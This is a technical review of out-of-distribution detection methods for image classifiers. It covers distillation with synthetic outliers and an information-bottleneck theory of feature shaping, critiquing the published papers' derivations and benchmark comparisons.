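| Training | FPR at 95% | AUROC (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 55.83 | 80.85 | 76.22 |
| Distillation | 51.45 | 83.50 | 77.42 |
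| Distillation, outliers from feature space | 48.72 | 84.41 | 77.66 |
| Both kinds of outliers, no distillation | 55.93 | 80.12 | 75.06 |
| Full method, best of three runs | 47.00 | 84.91 | 76.76 |
| Full method, mean of three runs | 51.30 | 83.36 | 76.89 |

Only the best run supports Gao and colleagues' conclusion that adding the mutual-information terms to distillation significantly improves detection. The full method's mean AUROC is 83.36%, with a standard deviation of 1.43 points, while distillation alone reached 83.50%. Using outliers from feature space only gave 84.41%, which is also within one standard deviation of the full method's mean.

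Without distillation, the mutual-information terms made detection and accuracy slightly worse than they were with ordinary training. Nearly all of the gain therefore seems to come from imitating a stronger network, which requires no outliers.

Two other experiments support the same conclusion. In one, with a ResNet-50 as the student, the full method raised the AUROC from 77.31% to 88.74%, but it also raised accuracy from 75.16% to 86.37%. Terms that separate outliers are unlikely to add 11 points of accuracy, but a strong teacher could.

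Performance with the nearest-neighbour score fell slightly, from 83.67% to 83.39%, and performance with softmax confidence was practically unchanged. If training had moved ID features away from where outliers fall, the nearest-neighbour score should have benefited, because it is based on distances between features.

Gao and colleagues also replaced their regularisation with the energy-based loss used in VOS and Dream-OOD, which gave an AUROC of 79.54%. They compare this with their full method, which includes distillation, but the closer comparison is with the mutual-information terms alone, which gave 80.12%. Both scores are below the 80.85% of a network that never trained on outliers.

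### Resemblance to the test outliers

The table lists the AUROC in % on individual outlier sets, with CIFAR-100 as ID data. These results give some indication of how much the stand-ins matter. The nearest-neighbour detector uses an ordinary network, and the other three columns use the energy score.

| Outliers | Ordinary training | Nearest neighbours | VOS | Outlier Aware Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
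| CIFAR-10 | 78.43 | 76.10 | 76.94 | 79.33 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 82.51 | 83.40 | 81.36 | 84.72 |
| MNIST | 81.36 | 84.91 | 79.91 | 86.82 |
| House numbers | 87.53 | 85.71 | 84.82 | 86.13 |
| Textures | 68.86 | 85.65 | 63.76 | 75.57 |
| Scenes | 86.39 | 86.27 | 85.04 | 87.62 |
| Average | 80.85 | 83.67 | 78.64 | 83.36 |

With CIFAR-100 as ID data, Outlier Aware Learning improved on ordinary training for five of the six outlier sets, with the largest gains on textures and digits. The average gain was 1.6 points on the two near sets, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and 3.0 points on the four far sets. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the gains were 0.5 and 2.0 points. However, the nearest-neighbour detector had a slightly higher average on CIFAR-100 without retraining. VOS, which also trains on synthetic outliers, was worse than ordinary training on every set.

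Methods that make outliers differently also do best on different test sets. On textures, Dream-OOD reached 88.82%, about 13 points above Outlier Aware Learning, but on scenes it was almost 8 points below, at 79.94%. These results would be consistent with each method helping mainly with outliers like its own, but none of the experiments varies the resemblance between synthetic and test outliers while keeping everything else fixed. The Dream-OOD figures come from its original paper, and the methods also differ in training. Distillation, for instance, improves detection in Outlier Aware Learning whatever the synthetic outliers look like.

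In later work on generated outliers, *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) finds that existing methods often produce outliers too far from the ID data to teach a network subtle distinctions. The smaller gains on near outliers are consistent with this finding, though near outliers are harder for most detectors.

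Moving the synthetic outliers closer is difficult because the class boundaries from which to step just outside the ID data are hard to locate, as *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out. A large nearest-neighbour distance is an imperfect guide because it may pick out an odd training image instead of a point near a boundary. Variety matters as well as distance. According to *GOOD* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), generators that start from slightly altered text embeddings produce too narrow a range of outliers, which limits how well detectors generalise to realistic ones. Outlier Aware Learning also steers its generator with altered embeddings, then averages away most of the detail that could distinguish one generated outlier from another.

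## Separating ID and outlier features with a divergence and a bottleneck

A designer who has no outliers to train on, real or synthetic, can assume a formula for the activations that outliers produce inside a network. Mondal, Jiang and Sundaramoorthi (2025), in *A Variational Information Theoretic Approach to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, do this for a trained classifier whose weights they leave unchanged. They apply a function to the activations of the layer before the output and compute an outlier score from the result. In their theory, this function minimises a loss that combines a KL divergence with a bottleneck. The bottleneck's target is O, which is 1 for outliers and 0 for ID inputs. An extended version followed in 2026.

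Other researchers had already found such functions by hand or with simpler objectives. Mondal and colleagues want to explain why those functions work and to derive a better one.

### Feature shaping

A classifier's output layer computes the logits as weighted sums of the previous layer's activations. Feature shaping changes the activations just before this step. Most methods apply the same function to every activation and then compute the energy score from the new logits.

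*ReAct* (2021) clips large activations by replacing each activation z with min(z, c), where c is set from ID data, for example at the 90th percentile. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the activation pattern that motivates this clipping in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On ID images, the average activation is nearly the same in every unit. On outliers, it varies much more across units, with sharp positive peaks in some of them. A peak can raise a logit and give an outlier an energy score similar to that of ID data. For example, an activation of 20 with a weight of 0.5 adds 10 to a logit, but only 1 after clipping at 2.

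ASH, from *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), removes a large share of an input's activations and lightly adjusts the rest. Its threshold depends on the whole input, so ASH may keep an activation value in one image and remove the same value in another. A single curve from original to adjusted values therefore cannot describe it.

Xu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *VRA*, derive a function g by minimising

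E_ID[(g(z) − z)²] − 2λ( E_ID[g(z)] − E_out[g(z)] ).

The first part keeps g(z) close to the original activation, and the second widens the gap between the ID and outlier means. The solution is

g(z) = z + λ(1 − p_out(z)/p_ID(z)).

With λ = 0.2, an activation value that is three times as common among outliers as among ID inputs falls by 0.4, and one that is half as common rises by 0.1. On ImageNet, this formula lowers very small and very large activations and raises those in between. Since the outlier density is unknown, the usable version of VRA sets activations below a low threshold to zero, clips those above a high threshold and leaves the rest unchanged.

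Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divide the range of activations into 100 intervals and give each one a multiplier. In their method, FS-OPT, they choose the multipliers to maximise the average gap between the largest logits of ID inputs and outliers. They fix the overall size of the multipliers, because multiplying every activation by 10 would make this gap ten times as wide without separating the groups any better. They also drop the outlier term, so each multiplier is proportional to its interval's average contribution to the largest logit on ID data. With three intervals that contribute 1, 4 and 2, the multipliers would be 0.38, 1.51 and 0.76.

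### The loss

Let Z be the original feature and Z̃ the reshaped one. The loss of Mondal and colleagues is

L = −D_sym + α[ I(Z;Z̃) − β I(Z̃;O) ],

D_sym = D( p(z̃|O=1) ‖ p(z̃|O=0) ) + D( p(z̃|O=0) ‖ p(z̃|O=1) ).

D_sym is the symmetrised KL divergence between the reshaped features of outliers and those of ID inputs. The coefficient α weights the whole bottleneck, and β sets the trade-off between relevance and compression within it.

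Changing the target from the class to O removes a weakness of the original bottleneck, whose loss does not depend on inputs that never occur in training. Outliers now have a positive probability, so the loss depends on where their features fall. However, the designer has to specify how outlier activations are distributed.

Both D_sym and the relevance term reward separation, but on different scales. If half the inputs are outliers, I(Z̃;O) cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. For two Gaussian groups with variance 1 whose means are 4 apart, I(Z̃;O) is 0.63 nats and D_sym is 16. At a distance of 8, the values are 0.69 and 64. The divergence thus keeps growing with distance after the groups have almost stopped overlapping, although this barely improves detection because the AUROC is already 99.8% at a distance of 4.

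The decomposition from the first section also applies here, because Z̃ depends on O only through Z:

I(Z;Z̃) = I(Z̃;O) + I(Z;Z̃|O).

The last term is the within-group information, which is what the reshaped feature still says about the original one when it is known whether the input is an outlier. The loss therefore equals

−D_sym + α[ I(Z;Z̃|O) − (β − 1) I(Z̃;O) ].

Mondal and colleagues argue that maximising the divergence alone is ill-posed and needs regularisation. The solution is indeed not unique, since any invertible function of Z achieves the maximum. But processing a feature never raises the KL divergence between two groups, so D_sym for Z̃ cannot exceed its value for Z. That value is finite in most of the cases they study, so the separation cannot grow without limit. In one case it is infinite, because the assumed outlier density falls very steeply towards zero at the centre of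 the ID data. By contrast, scaling can increase FS-OPT's gap between mean logits without limit.

The same inequality limits what any feature shaping can achieve without retraining the classifier. If the network gives a red triangle the same activations as a red square, no function of those activations can tell them apart. A detector with access to both distributions could compute their likelihood ratio directly from Z and would gain nothing from reshaping. Shaping can help only because the energy score is a fixed formula that uses the information in Z imperfectly. The loss does not include this score, and Mondal and colleagues leave adding it to future work.

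### A one-dimensional example

Suppose ID activations have mean 0, outlier activations have mean 1, and both are Gaussian with variance 1. Let the reshaped feature be Z̃ = WZ + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with variance 1. The means of the two groups are then W apart, and each group has variance 1 + W². This gives

D_sym = W²/(1 + W²),

I(Z;Z̃|O) = ½ ln(1 + W²).

At β = 1 the relevance term cancels, and the loss is

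L(W) = −W²/(1 + W²) + (α/2) ln(1 + W²).

Setting the derivative with respect to W² to zero gives W² = 2/α − 1 when α < 2. When α ≥ 2, the minimum is at W = 0, where the feature is pure noise. The table also lists the AUROC of the noisy feature used as the outlier score.

| α | Best W² | D_sym | Within-group information (nats) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | Grows without limit | Approaches 1 | Grows without limit | Approaches 76.0 |
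| 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 73.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 69.1 |
| 2 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 |

Without the bottleneck, no value of W is best, as Mondal and colleagues note, but increasing W² from 3 to infinity would add only 0.25 to the divergence.

Compression never helps detection in this example. The original activation has an AUROC of 76.0%, and a larger α lowers the AUROC of the noisy feature. If the detector drops the noise and uses the mean Wz, the AUROC stays at 76.0% for every positive W, because multiplying all the activations by a positive number does not change their order. Shaping can improve detection only if it is nonlinear or changes how activations combine in the logits.

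The paper's version of this calculation mistakenly computes I(Z;Z̃) from the variances within one group, which gives the within-group information and omits I(Z̃;O). Its β is therefore one too low, and the curve it labels β = 1 is the correct objective's curve at β = 2. The final formula also omits α and one of the two KL divergences. The general point still holds, because the corrected loss also has a minimum at a finite W.

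### From the loss to a curve

Optimising the joint distribution of thousands of activations is impractical, so Mondal and colleagues assume that the activations within each group are independent of each other and optimise the function for one activation at a time.

Under this assumption, the divergence of the whole feature equals the sum of the divergences of its activations. The two mutual informations need not add up this way, although the paper states that they do. If two activations both equal O and outliers make up half the inputs, each activation carries one bit about O. The sum is two bits, although O has only one. In a ResNet-50, this layer has 2,048 activations, so the sum could be many times the true relevance. Within-group information adds up, so the problem disappears at β = 1, but most of the paper's simulations use β = 10.

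For each activation z, they let the reshaped value follow a Gaussian with mean μ(z) and standard deviation σ_c(z). The mean plays the role of an ordinary shaping function. Given an ID distribution and an outlier distribution, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a grid of activations, and start with μ(z) = z and the same σ_c everywhere.
2. Compute the distribution of reshaped values in each group by adding up the Gaussians of all grid points, weighted by how common each activation is in that group.
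3. For each grid point, compute how the loss would change if nearby reshaped values became slightly more probable.
4. Convert these changes into gradients for μ and σ_c, take a small step against them and return to step 2.

This took less than a minute on one graphics processor. The problem is not convex, so the result may not be the best possible curve.

The divergence part of step 3 shows what the algorithm tries to preserve. Let ℓ(z) = p(z|O=1)/p(z|O=0) be the likelihood ratio of an activation, and ℓ(z̃) that of a reshaped value. Apart from terms that do not depend on z̃, the gradient of D_sym is

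[p(z|O=1) − p(z|O=0)] ln ℓ(z̃) − p(z|O=0) ℓ(z̃) − p(z|O=1)/ℓ(z̃).

For a given z, this expression is largest where ℓ(z̃) = ℓ(z). If an activation of 2 is five times as common among outliers as among ID data, the divergence term pulls it towards reshaped values with the same ratio. The divergence term therefore tends to preserve the likelihood ratio, which is all an ideal detector needs, while the compression term removes other detail about the activation.

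In every simulation, the best σ_c was above zero. Mondal and colleagues take this as a sign that random features are better than deterministic ones. But the compression term rules out σ_c = 0 whether or not noise helps detection, because a continuous activation without noise gives an infinite I(Z;Z̃) wherever μ has a nonzero slope, as explained in the second section. Their detector also uses only μ, not the random features.

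### Clipping and the suppression of small values

Mondal and colleagues ran the algorithm with a Gaussian ID distribution and three outlier distributions. The first was a Gaussian with a different mean, and the second was a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The third was a variant of the inverse Gaussian that puts outliers several standard deviations from the ID mean, where ID activations are rare. The table shows the resulting means for positive activations.

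| Assumed outliers | Small activations | Large activations, low α | Large activations, high α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Increase with z | Decrease with z | Nearly flat |
| Laplace | Set to zero | Decrease with z | Nearly flat |
| Inverse Gaussian variant | Set to zero | Decrease with z | Nearly flat |

All the curves rise between the small and large activations. Curves that flatten at large activations resemble ReAct's clipping, and curves that fall there resemble FS-OPT. Curves that set small activations to zero resemble VRA and ASH. Mondal and colleagues conclude that ReAct and FS-OPT may implicitly assume Gaussian outliers, with high and low regularisation respectively, while VRA and ASH seem to assume outliers with heavier tails.

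The likelihood ratio of outlier to ID may explain why small values disappear in the Laplace case. In the simulation, the ID distribution has a standard deviation of 0.66, the Laplace distribution has a scale of 1, and both are centred at zero. For activations between 0 and 1, the ratio stays between about 0.67 and 0.96, so these values barely help to identify outliers. At an activation of 2, the ratio is 11. Merging the small values reduces the information retained with little loss of separation, and a higher α widens the range that the algorithm merges.

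The theory's explanation of clipping is less convincing. ReAct clips because large outlier activations distort the score by raising the logits. In this theory, an unusually large activation is good evidence of an outlier, and clipping only removes the need to record its exact size. The two explanations produce similar curves but would imply different changes if the detector used another score.

Real activations only partly match the assumed distributions. In the histograms of Mondal and colleagues, ResNet-50 matches them best. Its ID activations resemble the positive half of a Gaussian, and its outlier activations resemble the positive half of a Laplace distribution. In the vision transformer ViT-B-16, both groups look Gaussian but have different variances. In MobileNetV2, both look like Laplace distributions. In the larger transformer ViT-L-16, many activations are exactly zero.

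Earlier results differ on how much knowing the outlier distribution helps. Zhao and colleagues compared multipliers computed from ID data alone with multipliers computed from the test outliers. The AUROC differed by less than 0.4 points on seven of eight outlier sets, but on ImageNet-O, using the test outliers raised it from 59.33% to 70.19%. Xu and colleagues report nearly perfect detection when they computed their optimal function from histograms that included the test outliers. Their formula adds a likelihood ratio to each activation, so it can use the outlier distribution much more directly than a multiplier chosen to widen an average gap.

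### A piecewise linear function

Since outlier distributions are unknown in practice, Mondal and colleagues replace the computed curves with a family of functions that roughly covers all of them. Each function consists of three straight segments:

f(z) = y₀ + (y₁ − y₀) z/z₁ for 0 ≤ z < z₁,

f(z) = y₂ + m₁(z − z₁) for z₁ ≤ z < z₂,

f(z) = y₂ + m₁(z₂ − z₁) + m₂(z − z₂) for z ≥ z₂.

The seven parameters are the breakpoints z₁ and z₂, the heights y₀, y₁ and y₂, and the slopes m₁ and m₂. The function can jump at z₁, from y₁ to y₂. For example, with z₁ = 0.5, z₂ = 2, y₀ = y₁ = 0, y₂ = 0.5, m₁ = 1 and m₂ = −0.5, an activation of 0.3 becomes 0, one of 1.2 stays the same, and one of 3 becomes 1.5.

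Tuning these parameters requires validation outliers as well as ID images. For ImageNet, the validation outliers are images of pure Gaussian noise. In the extended version, the search tries 80 random settings, then 20 chosen by Bayesian optimisation, which predicts promising settings from earlier results. It keeps the setting with the highest validation AUROC, whereas the 2025 version describes minimising FPR95.

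The search does not use α or β or estimate mutual information. Only the shape of the family comes from the theory, and the validation data determine everything else. Good benchmark results therefore support the objective only indirectly. A more direct test would fit the two distributions, compute the curve with the gradient algorithm at several values of α, and compare detection performance. Mondal and colleagues describe how to build such a detector, but their benchmarks use the tuned function.

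The family also contains earlier methods as special cases. Setting y₀ = 0, y₁ = y₂ = z₁, m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 0 gives ReAct with a threshold of z₂, and then changing y₁ to 0 gives VRA. A thorough search of the family should therefore do at least as well as either method on the validation data, even if the theory behind the family were wrong.

### Noisier outliers

In one experiment, Mondal and colleagues tried to connect the bottleneck to detection. They added Gaussian noise to ImageNet validation images at five strengths, with standard deviations from 25 to 255, and treated the noisy images as outliers for a ResNet-50. With more noise, most activations became smaller, but their averages varied more across units and had larger spikes, which resembles the pattern that motivated ReAct.

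For each noise level, they tuned the shaping function and then calculated its bottleneck value, I(Z;Z̃) − βI(Z̃;O), assuming Laplace outliers. The value fell as the noise increased. They conclude that noisier outliers require stronger bottleneck regularisation, which in their theory means more clipping.

The bottleneck value falls when compression increases or when relevance rises, so a lower value does not necessarily mean more compression. With β = 10, a feature with 2 nats of information about Z and 0.1 nats about O has a value of 1. If the information about O rises to 0.2 nats while the information about Z stays the same, the value drops to 0. Reporting the two terms separately would show which one changed.

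The calculation also depends on an assumption about noise in the feature. The tuned function is deterministic, so for a continuous activation I(Z;Z̃) is infinite unless the calculation adds noise or uses a coarse grid. The search did not vary α, so although the experiment shows an association between noisy outliers and a property of the tuned curve, it does not show that a stronger bottleneck penalty improves detection.

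### ImageNet and CIFAR results

The main benchmark uses ImageNet-1K as ID data and averages results over eight outlier sets, including plants and animals, scenes, textures and handwritten digits. The table gives FPR95 followed by AUROC, both in %. "VRA" is the version without amplification, labeled VRA-P in both papers' tables, and ASH-S is one of three variants of ASH.

| Method | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 |
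|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 69.3 / 76.3 | 72.6 / 77.4 | 69.8 / 77.4 | 70.6 / 78.4 |
| Energy, no shaping | 61.0 / 81.0 | 61.4 / 82.8 | 74.0 / 67.7 | 74.9 / 70.1 |
| ReAct | 42.3 / 86.5 | 54.2 / 85.4 | 73.8 / 76.9 | 76.2 / 81.1 |
| VRA | 38.0 / 88.6 | 50.0 / 86.8 | 98.4 / 35.7 | 99.6 / 16.7 |
| FS-OPT | 39.8 / 88.6 | 51.8 / 86.6 | 69.5 / 82.7 | 72.2 / 83.2 |
| Piecewise linear | 35.8 / 89.4 | 47.0 / 87.5 | 67.7 / 81.1 | 66.7 / 83.9 |
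| ASH-S | 34.7 / 90.3 | 43.8 / 88.2 | 99.5 / 18.5 | 99.4 / 18.6 |

Among the methods that treat each activation separately, the piecewise linear function had the lowest FPR95 on all four networks and the highest AUROC on three. On the ResNet-50, older methods had already achieved most of its improvement over the plain energy score. VRA had cut FPR95 by 23.0 points, and the piecewise linear function cut it by another 2.2. ASH-S did slightly better than the piecewise linear function on both convolutional networks.

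ASH-S and VRA did far worse than chance on the two transformers, usually giving ID images more outlier-like scores than they gave outliers. The piecewise linear function avoided this, but differences in tuning may explain part of its advantage. Mondal and colleagues tuned their function on each network's features, whereas their figures for the older methods match those published by Zhao and colleagues, who kept the settings from the original papers. With suitable thresholds, VRA leaves the features almost unchanged, so tuning it for a transformer should at least bring its performance close to that of the plain energy score.

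The gains were less consistent with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as ID data. The 2025 version tested a DenseNet and an MLP-Mixer, a small network without convolutions, on each dataset. The piecewise linear function had the lowest FPR95 of the element-wise methods in all four tests, but the highest AUROC in only one. With the MLP-Mixer, its AUROC was lower than the plain energy score's, at 81.67% against 82.84% on CIFAR-10 and 73.53% against 75.30% on CIFAR-100. Tuning for FPR95 may have improved detection at one threshold while worsening the overall ranking of ID and OOD inputs.

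These CIFAR tests also share data with the tuning. The validation outliers were a random subset of iSUN, a set of scene photographs that is also one of the eight test sets, and the ID validation images came from the CIFAR test splits. The ImageNet results avoid the overlap in outliers because the validation outliers there were Gaussian noise, which none of the eight test sets contains.

### OpenOOD and changes in appearance

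The extended version adds results on OpenOOD. With ImageNet-1K as ID data, the piecewise linear function had an average AUROC of 89.00%, just above ASH's 88.71%. The plain energy score averages about 84% on the same outlier sets, according to the benchmark's own figures. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the function reached 91.40%, above the energy score's 90.0% but below a nearest-neighbour detector's 92.19%.

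Another benchmark tests covariate shift, using images of the known classes whose appearance has changed as outliers. In the OBJECTS benchmark, which Jeong and colleagues used, corrupted images are ID data. The same behaviour can therefore raise a detector's score on one benchmark and lower it on the other.

On eight covariate-shift sets, with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, the average AUROCs were as follows.

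| Method | Average AUROC (%) | Rank among 21 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 71.73 | 1 |
| Piecewise linear | 71.23 | 2 |
| ASH | 70.44 | 3 |
| VRA | 69.31 | 5 |
| ReAct | 69.08 | 7 |
| Energy, no shaping | 69.04 | 8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 68.09 | 9 |

One of the eight sets accounts for about two thirds of the piecewise linear function's gain over the energy score. On that set, shaping raised the AUROC from 42.39%, which is worse than chance, to 53.97%, which is slightly better. On four of the other seven sets, the function did slightly worse than no shaping. The top-ranked method, temperature scaling, does not change the features.
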